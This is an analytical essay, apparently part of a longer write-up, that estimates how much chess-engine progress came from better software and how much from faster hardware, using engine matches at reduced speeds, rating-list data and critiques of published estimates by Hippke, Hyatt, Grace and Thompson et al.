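The 2021 post seems to allow even less time per move. On the ladder, Stockfish 8 reaches 2,850 at about 83,000 nodes a move. Hippke assumes that PCs searched about 200,000 nodes per second in 2000 and 100 million by 2021 or 2022. Extending that trend back at a steady rate puts PCs at 83,000 nodes per second in 1997, the year he gives for Kasparov's level, so his date fits one second per move. With three minutes per move, Stockfish would need only about 460 nodes per second, and the 386 from 1989 in Hippke's list searches 1,000 per second.

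At three minutes a move, the ladder gives a rating of about 3,000 for the 386 and about 3,200 for the 75 MHz Pentium. A 100 MHz 486, at three quarters of the speed that hammerklavier measured on a 133 MHz AMD chip, would rate between 3,000 and 3,030, well above the 2,850 that Hippke reported. The short thinking time also accounts for part of the narrowing lead in Hippke's first graph. The graph ends with a 33 MHz 486, which in effect searches only 27,000 nodes a move and rates about 2,600. At the speeds measured on a real 33 MHz 486, it would search between 90,000 and 360,000 nodes in three minutes.

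The 2020 post is also inconsistent about how much computing Stockfish needs for a rating of 3,000. Hippke writes that the engine falls below that level at a few thousand MIPS, but in the data behind the graph it does so near 190 MIPS and is still rated about 3,240 at a few thousand. He probably meant a few hundred MIPS, since he describes the drop from 100,000 as two to three orders of magnitude. In a comparison with the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero, he says that Stockfish reaches 3,000 with half the computing of a 200 MHz Pentium, which is also about 190 MIPS. He later gave the same rating for a 300 MHz Pentium II, which is at least three times that fast.

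### Checks against other engines

If timing problems made the rating gaps between steps of the ladder too small, they also made the ratings at its lower end too high. Self-play would have had the opposite effect, by exaggerating the rating drop at each step. Matches against unrelated engines at similar node budgets avoid both problems.

Roman Zhukov's test, on a later page of *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*, comes closest to simulating a 386. He gave a Stockfish version from April 2020 an average of 187,000 nodes a move, the equivalent of 1,000 nodes per second for three minutes. He also reduced its minimum thinking time to zero and the time it reserves for delays to a millisecond. Its opponent, Fruit 2.1, was a leading engine of 2005 and averaged 157 seconds a move on a 2010 processor. Stockfish scored 70.5% over 100 games, a lead of 151 Elo points with a margin of error of about 54,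 even though Fruit searched almost 1,500 times as many nodes.

Zhukov lists Fruit as "2800+", so Stockfish's result implies a rating of at least 2,950. But the version tested was newer than Stockfish 8. If it had the same 150-point lead over Stockfish 8 that version 11 has at modern speeds, Stockfish 8 would be at about 2,800. Fruit was probably stronger than its listed rating on such a fast computer, which would raise both figures.

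In Feh's own test, Stockfish 11 searched 120,000 nodes a move and scored 54.5% over 200 games against Gaviota 1.0, which CCRL rates at 2861. To save time, Feh had cut both engines' thinking time to a third. In a separate match, Stockfish gained 244 points when its nodes were tripled to 360,000. Feh doubted that Gaviota would gain more than 150 to 200 points from tripled thinking time. On that assumption, Stockfish 11 would lead Gaviota by at least 75 points at full thinking time, which puts its rating at about 2940 or higher. The ladder gives Stockfish 8 a rating of about 3060 at 360,000 nodes.

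The largest test is by Marco Meloni, who played more than 110,000 games for *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (2021). He used Stockfish 13 and based his rating scale on Fruit 2.2.1, which was rated 2830 on the Swedish list when running on a 1,200 MHz Athlon. Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 nodes a move to beat it. The ladder's figure of 83,000 nodes for a 2850 rating looks similar, but the ladder used Stockfish 8, and Stockfish 13, which is several years newer, should have needed fewer nodes. The Swedish and CCRL scales may also differ.

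These tests suggest that Hippke's ladder somewhat overrates Stockfish 8. A reasonable estimate is 2,800 to 3,000 on a 386 or an early 486 at tournament pace, and perhaps 200 points more on a 75 MHz Pentium. These are engine ratings, and how they relate to human ratings is much less certain. In the forum thread *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?*, members' estimates of the speed Stockfish needs for grandmaster strength ranged from 1,000 to 150,000 nodes per second.

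### Newer versions

Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network called NNUE, designed to run on ordinary processors. Meloni compared Stockfish 13 with the network on and off. Below about 700 to 800 nodes a move, the two were equal, and the older evaluation was sometimes better. With more search, the network's advantage grew until the older evaluation needed 16 times as many nodes to match it. The older evaluation is about twice as fast, which reduces the network's lead in real games from about 100 points to 50 or 60. In *The Stockfish ELO problem* (2022), John Kominek reported the same relationship between the two evaluations for Stockfish 15.

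The network might have less of an advantage over the older evaluation on an old PC, because it runs fastest with processor instructions that 1990s chips lacked. There is one secondhand report of a test on late-1990s hardware. In *Stockfish with new NNUE architecture and bigger net released* (2021), a forum member called kek w wrote that someone had tried both evaluations on a Pentium III and found the older one still much weaker. The post doesn't give the score or the number of games. A typical 486 or early Pentium could hardly run the network, which would fill the machine's memory by itself.

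*The future of computer chess* (Zhukov, 2025) quotes a tester who concluded that Stockfish 17.1 becomes superhuman at around 100 nodes per second. At that speed it would search 18,000 nodes in three minutes, and Hippke's ladder gives Stockfish 8 a rating of only about 2,460 for that many nodes. Five years earlier, Feh had predicted that Stockfish would never reach even grandmaster level at 100 nodes per second, and Kaufman had called the idea "ridiculous".

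If the tester is right, programs have gained around 400 rating points at this node count since 2016. However, the test used an old engine in place of a strong human, and a node takes more computation in Stockfish 17.1 than in Stockfish 8. The tester also doubted that recent versions could run on very old hardware. The newer results make a higher rating plausible for a PC from the end of the 1990s, but they don't justify changing the estimate for a 386 or 486.

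## How much faster a computer does an old engine need?

The tests so far ran a new engine at the speed of an old computer. Experimenters have also done the reverse, giving the older engine the faster computer. If the two engines then play equally well, the difference in speed between their computers is the compute the newer engine saves.

### One core against four

In 2008, while the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) was moving its tests from a single-core 1.2 GHz Athlon to a quad-core 2.4 GHz Intel Q6600, it played engines on the two machines against each other. Uri Blass quoted two of the results that year in a forum thread, *Hardware vs Software*. Rybka 3 on the Athlon had scored 20–19 against Deep Shredder 11 and 20–20 against Zappa Mexico II, both running on the Q6600.

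The association's match record, in *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020), gives the final score against Shredder as 20–20 and includes two other leading engines of the time.

| Engine | Rating on the Athlon | Rating on the quad-core | Score on the quad-core against Rybka 3 on the Athlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 3 | 3072 | 3194 | – |
| Zappa Mexico II | – | 3065 | 20–20 |
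| Fritz 11 | 2912 | 3059 | 20–20 |
| Hiarcs 12 | – | 3018 | 18.5–21.5 |
| Shredder 11 | 2897 | 3015 | 20–20 |

Rybka scored 81.5 points out of 160 in these four matches, a lead of 7 Elo points. If a third of the games were drawn, the margin of error is about 44 Elo points. Rybka on the slow machine was therefore roughly as strong as its rivals on the fast one.

Four cores at 2.4 GHz provide eight times as many clock cycles as one core at 1.2 GHz. The difference in speed is uncertain, because the newer chip does more in each cycle but four cores are less than four times as effective as one. The three engines with ratings on both machines gained between 118 and 147 points from the quad-core. If the eightfold increase is counted as three doublings, they gained about 40 to 50 points per doubling, somewhat more than the 35 that forum members had inferred from the Swedish list in 2003. ChessBase's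 *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* reproduces the September 2008 list, which shows gains of 130 to 166 points, but Rybka had then played only 190 games on the Athlon.

Shredder, Zappa and the others were Rybka's contemporaries, so these matches alone show little about progress over time. Blass pointed out that Shredder and Zappa were both clearly stronger than Fruit, the leading single-processor engine of 2005. He concluded that three years of software progress had improved engines more than a tenfold increase in speed would have, and that hardware had not improved that much. On the Athlon, Rybka 3's SSDF rating was 242 points higher than Fruit 2.2.1's.

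Robert Hyatt called such comparisons amateurish because programs from 1995 also varied in strength. He wanted to know which new techniques had produced the gain, so he switched them off one at a time in his own engine, Crafty. His objection has some merit. If engines from the same period can differ by a factor of eight in the computing they need to play equally well, a comparison between two engines from different years partly measures the difference between their programmers. Comparing the best engine of each year, as Blass did with Fruit and Rybka, reduces this problem.

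### A phone against a desktop

Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tested a much larger difference in speed. He had heard two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, claim that faster computers accounted for all the progress of the previous ten years. In September 2014 he ran Komodo 8, a leading engine of the day, on a 2013 LG phone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a quad-core Intel i7 desktop. Komodo won 5–1, with four wins and two draws. Deep Shredder 10 was eight years old, not ten as Regan says. Silver also owned Shredder 8, from 2004, but his copy could use only one core.

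Silver timed Komodo on the phone and the desktop as it searched 20 plies from the starting position, and found the phone about 50 times slower. He later gave the raw figures in the forum thread *Komodo Android Experiment*. The phone took 580 seconds in both runs, and the desktop took 14 seconds in one and 7 in the other, so the ratio is 41 or 83 depending on the desktop run. A reader who ran a similar comparison on his own phone and desktop got a ratio of 41.

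Komodo's share of the points was 5/6, which gives

*d* = 400 × log₁₀((5/6) / (1/6)) = 400 × log₁₀ 5 ≈ 280

Silver assumed that Shredder's rating on the i7 was at least 2,800, since it was rated 2,770 on a slower single-core machine. He concluded that Komodo's rating on the phone was well over 3,000.

Six games are too few to support the figure of 280. The formula for the 95% margin gives 227 points either way, and it is accurate only for closer matches. If two equal engines each win a third of their games and draw the rest, one particular engine scores at least five points in about one six-game match in 26 (28 of the 729 equally likely sequences of results). At the other extreme, an engine 600 points stronger could easily concede two draws in six games. The match therefore makes it likely that Komodo was stronger despite the slower machine, but it is weak evidence of how much stronger.

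If Komodo was at least level, eight years of software progress cut the compute needed by a factor of about 50 or more. Silver put the gain from a doubling in speed at 50 to 60 Elo, so a real lead of 280 points would be worth about five more doublings, and Shredder would have needed a computer more than a thousand times as fast as the phone to match it. That figure shouldn't carry much weight, because it depends heavily on six games.

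Readers raised several objections:

- **Speed ratio.** One reader said that general benchmarks put phones only 8 to 10 times behind desktops. For this match, however, the relevant ratio is the one for chess engines.
- **Old software on a new chip.** Silver measured the ratio with Komodo, and a program from 2006 may not use a 2014 processor efficiently. He replied that he wanted to show how much speed Komodo was giving up. That is reasonable, but it means Shredder's own advantage could have been smaller than 50 to 1.
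- **Openings.** Silver set the first few moves, and a reader complained that Shredder had lost as White from inferior positions, including one in which White sacrifices a pawn. But the engines played each opening twice with colours reversed, and Komodo won that one from both sides.
- **Depth.** Another reader argued that Komodo won only because it searched deeper, so the desktop's extra processing power didn't matter. But searching deeper on a slower machine is part of the software improvement that Silver was trying to show.

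The way Silver ran the games may be a bigger weakness. The phone version of Komodo was designed for analysis and couldn't play against an opponent, so he entered Shredder's moves by hand and told Komodo when to move. This gave him control over how Komodo used its time, and he was writing for a company that sold the program. One reader suggested running both engines on the same desktop and giving Komodo a fiftieth of the time, which would have removed Silver's influence and allowed many more games.

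The SSDF's ratings support Silver's general conclusion. Silver names Shredder 8 as the best engine of 2004. The SSDF tested a multiprocessor version on the quad-core and rated it 2889, 183 points below Rybka 3 on the much slower Athlon.

### A thousand losses

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (July 2021), Hippke tried to measure how strong a 1990s engine would be on a modern computer. He and Christiano had both favoured Fritz, a leading program of 1997, but versions from before 2001 can't communicate with current match software. He used Rebel 6 instead, because its author, Ed Schröder, had made it compatible. Stockfish won all 1,000 games against it.

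A run of 1,000 losses gives only a lower limit on the gap, about 1,130 points at 95% confidence. An engine that drew 0.3% of its games would have only a 5% chance of playing 1,000 without a draw.

By coincidence, this limit is also the difference between the two ratings Hippke started from, 3544 for Stockfish 13 on a modern computer and 2415 for Rebel 6 on a 90 MHz Pentium. He expected one draw in 2,199 games at that gap, but the Elo formula gives the weaker side one point in about 665 games, or one draw in about 333. A draw rate of one in 2,199 would need a gap of about 1,460 points. Hippke estimated that ten draws would take 15 days to collect on one core, at a minute per game. At the correct rate, they would take a little over two days.

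The lower limit is surprisingly high. Rebel should play better on a modern computer than on a Pentium, so the gap should have been well below the listed 1,130 points. The SSDF tested many engines on more than one machine, so its ratings give a rough idea of how much an engine of that period gains from faster hardware. On average, engines gained 79 points from a 90 MHz Pentium to a 200 MHz one, 69 more from there to a 450 MHz AMD chip, and 90 more from there to the Athlon, for a total of about 240 points. Adding that total to Hippke's starting figure would put Rebel 6 at about 2,650 on the Athlon. Sandin and Haworth list Rebel 6 at only 2,308 on the Pentium, which would put it at about 2,550 on the Athlon.

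Even with the lower figure, the gap to Stockfish would be about 1,000 points, and 1,000 games should have produced about six draws, with less than a 1 in 500 chance of none. Something in the trial or the ratings must therefore be misleading. Rebel ran through an adaptor that used up some of its time, which may have weakened it. Hippke's published command also doesn't load a set of starting positions, so many of the 1,000 games may have been near-copies of one another. The ratings may also be unreliable over such a large range, because engines this far apart hardly ever play each other.

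Engines of intermediate strength would help measure large gaps in strength. The forum member michiguel compared this to finding the height of a building by measuring each storey. For Rebel, it would mean playing a series of progressively stronger engines, all on the same modern computer. Hippke noted that slowing Stockfish until the match was even would be easier, but that would show how little computing Stockfish needs to match Rebel, not how much Rebel would need to match Stockfish.

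### Two versions of Stockfish

Hippke got a usable measurement by comparing two engines closer in strength. He gave Stockfish 3, from 2013, more and more time until it was level with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing (he put the range at 30 to 35). Over the same eight years, good processors for less than $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, going from 10 million nodes per second to 78 million. Running the 2013 engine on a 2021 processor would therefore have provided three of the five doublings in computing it needed.

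The range of 30 to 35 looks too narrow. Hippke describes sets of 100 rounds. If that means 100 games, half of them drawn, the margin of error is 48 Elo points. At 70 points per doubling, that equals a factor of 1.6 in time, so a single set could not distinguish a factor of 20 from a factor of 50. Hippke tried many different time settings, which would have reduced the error, but he did not publish the individual scores or the number of sets.

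His Elo figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. He reports that eight times the computing closed 189 points of the gap, or 63 points per doubling. If 32 times the computing closed the whole gap, the last two doublings were worth 95 points each using the CCRL list's gap of 379 points, or 221 each using the Stockfish project's gap of 631. But later doublings should be worth less than earlier ones. The gap in Hippke's own matches may have been smaller than either figure. The factor of 32 doesn't depend on the size of the gap, because it comes from the point at which the engines were level.

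Tests by the Stockfish developers suggest that newer engines save more compute in longer games. According to *Useful data*, version 14 needs about 6 times as much time to match version 17 in games of ten seconds a side, but about 16 times as much in games of a minute a side. The figure of 16 is a modest extrapolation, because the largest handicap tested was 8 to 1, at which version 17 was still 46 points ahead with one set of openings and 7 with the other. Hippke's earlier experiment used only very fast games, with at most 30 seconds of thinking time, and assumed that longer games would give the same result. If Stockfish 3 and 13 behave like versions 14 and 17, the compute saving at tournament pace is well above a factor of 32.

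### The 1995 world championship

Fritz won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995. In December 2021, Christiano used Hippke's graphs to compare it with Stockfish 8. He chose that version because it came before the neural-network versions, whose strength depends more on computing done during development. A team with modern software could have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used, and one with modern hardware could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on computing.

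Christiano and Hippke don't appear to have published a full account of the comparison, so readers can't check the graphs or the time limits behind them. But published figures give a rough idea of whether the two factors are plausible.

The SSDF rated Fritz 3 at 2247 and Fritz 4 at 2236 on a 90 MHz Pentium. On Hippke's ladder, Stockfish 8 reaches about 2,240 at 8,500 nodes a move. A Pentium 90 should search about 1.3 million nodes in three minutes, roughly 150 times as many. But the SSDF list and the ladder use different scales. If matching the Fritz programs took a ladder rating 200 points higher, Stockfish would need twice as many nodes, and the reduction in compute would fall to a factor of about 80. A factor of 50 is therefore plausible, if a little low.

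Going by the Stockfish speeds in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, an AMD 5950X from 2021 is about 11,500 times as fast as a 75 MHz Pentium, which fits Christiano's "far more than 1,000". That figure is for all 16 cores together, or about 720 times the Pentium's speed per core. A program that can use only one core would leave the other 15 idle.

Christiano concluded that software progress looks far more important when the target is the strength of 2015 engines, because it is practically impossible to scale the old programs up to that level. He had anticipated this kind of difference in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* with an invented example. In it, the new engine needs only 1% of the old computer's power to beat the old engine, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's power to compete with the new one. The new software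 therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor of 100 at the old level of strength and 10,000 at the new one.

### Why old engines can't catch up

Each doubling of computing adds fewer rating points as thinking time grows. The older engine has to make up the gap at long thinking times, where a doubling adds little, so the compute saving depends on the level of play. If both engines gained 70 points from every doubling, an engine 210 points behind would need three doublings, or eight times as much computing, at every level.

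Stockfish 14 needed more doublings of its thinking time to match Stockfish 17 in long games than in short ones. At equal times, version 17 led by 165 points in the short games and by 164 in the long ones, with the same openings. Giving version 14 eight times as much time improved its result by 183 points in the short games, or 61 per doubling, but by only 118 in the long ones, or 39 per doubling.

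The old engine still gains from extra speed, and at short thinking times it can gain more than a new one. In a test with one set of openings, at five seconds a side plus 0.05 seconds per move, Stockfish 7 gained 38 points from 20% more time and Stockfish 15 gained 25. The older version stays behind only because it needs so many doublings of speed to catch up.

Laskos's rule of thumb for Houdini 3 gives an idea of how quickly the cost rises. Adding up the gains from successive doublings gives a total of about

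26,100 × (1 / ln *N*₁ − 1 / ln *N*₂)

points for an increase from *N*₁ to *N*₂ nodes a move. Starting at 10 million nodes, Houdini would need about 1,300 times as much computing to gain 500 points. The next 500 points would require another factor of about 150 million. These numbers go far beyond the range that Laskos tested, so they are only illustrative. But they show why a factor of 10,000 in hardware can bring an old engine a long way and still leave it hopelessly short of a newer one.

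Someone replying to Christiano suggested a simpler formula, as a rough guess from the graph, in which strength equals the logarithm of the logarithm of computing plus a software term that grows steadily with time. If computing grows exponentially, hardware adds less strength each year while software adds the same amount, so software eventually accounts for most of the improvement. For Houdini, the returns from extra computing shrink even faster than this formula implies.

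Part of the difference between old and new engines comes from pruning. *Useful data* records how many nodes each version of Stockfish needs to reach a given depth from the starting position.

| Depth in plies | Nodes for Stockfish 10 | Nodes for Stockfish 17 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27,000 | 3,600 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 4.2 million | 0.63 million | 6.6 |
| 30 | 135 million | 6.3 million | 21 |
| 49 | – | – | 338 |

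The newer version's advantage changes little between 10 and 20 plies, then grows rapidly. Extra speed therefore adds more depth for the new engine than for the old one, especially on fast computers. In *Hardware vs Software*, a member called CRoberson applied the same reasoning to a longer period. He estimated that each extra ply multiplied the work by 4 in the early 1990s and by 2 in 2008. A 20-ply search would therefore have taken 4²⁰ / 2²⁰, or slightly more than a million, times as much work in the early 1990s as in 2008.

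These ratios overstate the gain in strength. As Blass replied, engines that prune more also play worse at the same depth, because they examine fewer alternatives. Stockfish 17 reaches 49 plies with 338 times fewer nodes than Stockfish 10, but that doesn't mean it plays 338 times more efficiently. Matches at different time limits avoid this problem, so their smaller ratios are better estimates of the compute saving.

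Old programs also have practical limits that faster hardware can't remove. Silver's copy of Shredder 8 could use only one core, and Rebel 6 accepts at most 512 MB for its hash table. A programmer could remove such limits, but the result would no longer be the original engine.

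## Why do the estimates of the software share disagree?

A compute saving applies to one pair of engines at one level of play. People who argue about computer chess usually want a more general figure, the percentage of all progress that came from better programs. Published estimates range from about 12% to about 70%, partly because the data differ, but in large part because of how each author calculated the share. A September 2010 dispute between two engine programmers illustrates this.

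### Hyatt's test of Crafty

Robert Hyatt compared Crafty 10.18, the version of his chess engine that he ran in 1995, with Crafty 23.4, his strongest version. He recompiled the old version for 64-bit computers without changing the engine itself, then played both versions against the same opponents on the same cluster hardware, with the same starting positions and time limits. In *Final results*, posted under the name bob, he reported two runs of 30,000 games for each version. The new version averaged 2850 Elo and the old one 2490, with error margins of 3 or 4 points. Hyatt credited the whole 360-point gap to software.

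Crafty 10.18 was already a fairly modern program. According to Hyatt's posts in *harware vs software advances*, it used null-move pruning and futility pruning, which, near the end of a line, skips moves that can't plausibly rescue a bad position. It lacked late move reductions, and its evaluation differed from the newer program's mainly in how it scored king safety. The 360 points therefore leave out some of the most valuable search ideas, because Crafty 10.18 already had them.

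For the hardware, Hyatt first needed a speed ratio. In 1995 Crafty 10.18 had searched 30,000 nodes per second on his 133 MHz Pentium, which scales down to about 20,000 on a 90 MHz one. He put the same version at 30 million on a six-core Intel i7 of 2010. To allow for the inefficiency of parallel search, he reduced this figure with a formula that he had fitted to thousands of test positions:

speed-up = 1 + 0.7 × (*n* − 1)

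where *n* is the number of cores. Six cores are worth 4.5 by this formula, so the useful speed is 30 million / 6 × 4.5, or 22.5 million nodes per second. Dividing by 20,000 gives 1,125. Hyatt rounded this down to 1,024, which is exactly ten doublings.

He then needed the value of a doubling. He ran the old version again with half its normal time and with a quarter of it, while the opponents kept theirs. The first halving cost 76 Elo and the second another 88. Taking 80 as a rough average, he valued ten doublings at 800 points, so that

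software share = 360 / (360 + 800) = 31%

Hyatt attributed one third of the progress to software (360 rating points) and two thirds to hardware (800 points). The software figure is based on 120,000 games, but most of the hardware figure is extrapolated from two halvings of computer speed to ten. Hyatt expected the rating loss per halving to keep growing at lower speeds, which would raise the hardware share further. He wrote that he didn't particularly trust either total, but was reasonably certain that the ratio between them would not change by much.

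### Dailey's reply

Dailey had already used Hyatt's interim results to argue the opposite. In *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, posted under the name Don, he started with the 377-point gap between the two versions of Crafty. He added 300 points because Crafty was no longer among the best engines, and Rybka 4 was more than 300 points ahead of it. That made 677 points of software progress in 15 years. At 60 Elo per doubling of speed, a computer would have to become about 2,500 times faster to add as much, but Hyatt's ratio of raw search speeds was 1,500.

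Dailey thought that even 1,500 was too high, because of how it counted cores and because Crafty's 64-bit design favoured the newer chip. The older program Rebel ran only about 100 times faster on one modern core than on a 90 MHz Pentium, although Dailey accepted that recompiling Rebel would raise this figure, perhaps to nearly 200. He also objected to the choice of computers, because workstations faster than the Pentium were on sale in 1995, while the i7 was near the top of the market in 2010.

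Hyatt answered in the same thread that nearly everyone in computer chess used Intel PCs in both years. He argued that if the fastest machine of 1995 counted, he could pick a Cray supercomputer that outperformed any single-chip PC of 2010, and the comparison would then show no hardware progress at all. The speed ratio depends on what the comparison holds fixed, whether price, make of chip or position in the market. But Hyatt's choice seems better for estimating what ordinary players could run at home.

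The table recomputes the share from Hyatt's final figure of 360 points, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Software gain | Hardware gain | Software share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyatt's own: ten doublings at 80 Elo | 360 | 800 | 31% |
| A doubling is worth 60 Elo | 360 | 600 | 38% |
| 300 points added for Rybka, a doubling worth 80 | 660 | 800 | 45% |
| 300 points added for Rybka, a doubling worth 60 | 660 | 600 | 52% |
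| The same, with a smaller hardware factor | 660 | 540 | 55% |

The last row uses two corrections Dailey proposed, counting four cores instead of six and dividing by 1.5 for the 64-bit design. They reduce the hardware factor to about 520, or nine doublings.

The 300 points for Rybka change the software share more than anything else in the table. The disagreement over them is about which question to answer, not about the data. Hyatt measured the progress of Crafty, but a forum member called rbarreira replied that the original argument was about chess programs in general. Applying Hyatt's results to that question required knowing how close Crafty had been to the best engine in each year. Hyatt said it had been competitive with any engine in the mid-1990s, when two versions of it finished third and fourth in the 1996 world microcomputer championship. He estimated that by 2010 it was about 300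 points behind Rybka on the rating lists, or perhaps 200 without opening books.

Hyatt was nevertheless reluctant to count those points as software progress, because nobody knew where they came from. Crafty might have a serious flaw, or Rybka might make better use of new hardware. But a flaw in Crafty 23.4 would be a good reason not to use it as the best program of 2010, which supports rbarreira's correction. The stronger objection is that the leading program of 1995 may already have been ahead of Crafty. If it was 100 points ahead, the software gain falls from 660 to 560 and the share in the third row from 45% to 41%.

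### Longer games

The length of the games matters at least as much as these assumptions. Another member asked how Crafty could have beaten grandmasters online in 1995 if it was more than 1,100 points weaker than in 2010. Hyatt replied that it had beaten them only in blitz, and that a more realistic scale would probably compress the software and hardware gains equally. He gave no evidence that both would compress equally, and some evidence suggests they would not.

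The speed of the test games may explain part of the disagreement. Hyatt usually gave each side ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, which works out to about a quarter of a second a move. By Laskos's rule of thumb for Houdini, going from 20,000 to 22.5 million nodes per second adds nearly 1,400 Elo at that pace but only about 550 at three minutes a move. Crafty is a different engine, and three minutes a move is far beyond the range Laskos tested, so only the ratio between the two figures is used here. If Hyatt's 800-point hardware gain shrank by the same ratio, it would be about 320 points. The software gain might shrink less, since Stockfish 17's lead over version 14 was almost the same in short and long games. If the software gain stayed at 360 points, software's share would be 53%, even without any adjustment for Rybka.

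The Swedish rating list supports a hardware figure of about this size. In games at tournament pace, its average gains between successive machines add up to about 370 points from the 90 MHz Pentium to the quad-core Q6600. Hyatt's cluster used Intel chips of the same generation as the Q6600, and one core of these chips searched 4 million nodes per second. His formula would make four such cores about 620 times as fast as the Pentium. At 80 Elo per doubling, that would be worth 740 points, twice the gain in the Swedish games. This may be partly because other engines gained less from 64-bit chips than Crafty did.

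With 370 points for hardware, software's share is 49% counting Crafty alone and 64% after adding the 300 points for Rybka. These figures are still rough because the software and hardware gains come from different sets of games, but they suggest that Hyatt's estimate of one third is low for games at tournament pace.

### Shares from historical records

Another method, which requires no new games, is to take the recorded progress of chess programs and subtract an estimate of what hardware contributed. Grace (2013) did this in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that also covered five areas outside game playing. She concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, which makes them about one third to one half of the total.

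For chess, Grace found that the best programs had gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades. She called estimates of hardware's contribution very noisy, but consistent with about half of that gain. Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. In tests, three Go programs gained about 100 Elo per doubling of computing, with smaller gains as the programs got stronger. Grace again attributed about half of the progress to hardware.

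Noise in the estimates matters a great deal when software's share is calculated by subtracting hardware gains from total gains. In the 2010 dispute, Hyatt valued hardware progress at 30 to 35 Elo a year, assuming that speed doubled every two years. Dailey thought that a programmer who found 2 Elo a month, or 24 a year, was just about keeping up with the hardware. If total progress was 50 Elo a year, software's share is 30% to 40% using Hyatt's rate and 52% using Dailey's.

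Grace also pointed out a flaw in an earlier estimate. The computer scientists David Levy and Monty Newborn had tried to confirm that an extra ply was worth 200 points by looking at the years from 1978 to 1989, when faster hardware deepened the search and the best programs gained about 200 points for each extra ply. This method works only if software made roughly no progress in those eleven years. Grace found that implausible, and cited a much later example in which a newer version of Rybka was rated about 200 points higher than the 2006 version on equivalent hardware.

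### Computing power as the only variable

The same difficulty affects the best-known academic estimate. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson, Ge and Manso collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They reported that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement.

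Their chess records run from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against humans, and later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship. For 31 programs, they fitted a straight line:

Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(computing power)

where computing power is the number of positions searched per second. Ten times as much computing therefore goes with 242 more points, or 73 per doubling. The fit has an R² of 0.88, meaning that differences in computing power account for 88% of the variance in the ratings. Thompson and colleagues attribute the other 12% to everything else, including algorithms that improved independently of computing.

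The Go analysis used 104 observations since 1990, measured computing in floating-point operations, and inferred ratings from the opponents' ranks and the handicaps given. The slope was almost the same as for chess, at 246 rating points for a tenfold increase in computing, but the R² was only 0.49.

R² measures how closely the points follow the line, not how much of the progress computing caused. In the Go data, each tenfold increase in computing went with a gain of 246 Elo points. Computing grew by 0.29 powers of ten a year, which corresponds to 71 of the 84 points gained per year. By that calculation, computing accounts for 85% of progress in Go, although the R² is 49%. For chess, the same calculation gives 34 of 37.6 points a year, or 90%.

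Even those percentages are too high if software improved at the same time. The model has no variable for software, so every gain made while computers were getting faster counts as an effect of computing. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They defend their causal language by citing experiments in each field in which more computing improved the results. Those experiments show that computing helps, but not that it accounted for nine tenths of the progress.

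A standard check compares changes in computing power from one observation to the next with changes in performance, which removes the upward trend they share. In Thompson and colleagues' appendix, this reduces the chess slope from 242 to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and the R² falls to 0.03. The chess result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the paper's text reports significant relationships in every area. The Go result holds up better, with a slope of 209 and an R² of 0.24. Thompson and colleagues note that the check is strict because it requires new hardware to have its effect immediately. The chess check is also questionable because it uses 82 observations while the main model uses 31, and its typical error is 1,767 Elo, which is implausibly large for differences between successive programs.

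The experiments on old hardware provide a more direct test of the chess model. A 386 runs Stockfish at about 1,000 positions per second, for which the line predicts a rating of

1,078 + 242 × 3 = 1,804

Evidence from slowed-down engines puts Stockfish 8 at 2,800 to 3,000 on such a machine. That is at least 1,000 points above the model's line, and the model's typical error is 180. The historical tournament records include no 2016 program running on a 1989 computer. Thompson and colleagues mention Hippke's estimate for Stockfish-era software on a 100 MHz 486, but they don't compare it with their model.

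### Which change comes first?

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke attributed 30% to 50% of progress between 2013 and 2021 to computing and 50% to 70% to algorithms. He divided the 189 points that Stockfish 3 gained from the period's eightfold hardware improvement by its gap to Stockfish 13. Computing's share was 50% using the CCRL list's gap of 379 points, and 30% using the gap of 631 points from the Stockfish project's own tests.

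The division uses the wrong total. Both gaps compare the two versions at equal computing, so they consist entirely of software progress. Total progress is the software gain plus the hardware gain:

software share = 379 / (379 + 189) = 67%, or 631 / (631 + 189) = 77%

Hippke's measurements therefore imply a larger software share than he claimed. His earlier rough estimate, under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, used the right total. He attributed 700 points to eight years of Stockfish versions and 375 to faster computers, which makes the software share 65%. The 375 is doubtful, because he derived it from a 400-fold increase in computing, which would be worth about 600 points at his assumed 70 per doubling.

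Adding the two gains like this also assumes that the hardware changed first. The old engine gains 189 points by moving to the new computer, and then the new engine replaces it. If the software changed first, the new engine would replace the old one on the 2013 computer, and the hardware gain would be whatever Stockfish 13 got from eight times the computing. The two hardware gains need not be equal. Hyatt's sum has the same limitation, because he slowed down only the 1995 version of Crafty.

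Uri Blass gave an example in the forum thread *Hardware vs Software*, using invented ratings for the programs and computers of 1998 and 2008.

| | 1998 computer | 2008 computer |
|---|---|---|
| **1998 program** | 2500 | 3000 |
| **2008 program** | 3000 | 3400 |

Total progress is 900 points. If the program changes first, software gains 500 points and hardware the remaining 400, so software's share is 56%. If the computer changes first, hardware gains 500 and software 400, and the share is 44%. Blass called it half and half, which is also the average of the two orders:

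software gain = ½ × [(3000 − 2500) + (3400 − 3000)] = 450

and 450 is half of 900. Economists and game theorists know this kind of average as the Shapley value. It treats both causes alike and always adds up to the total, but it is only a convention for sharing out the points.

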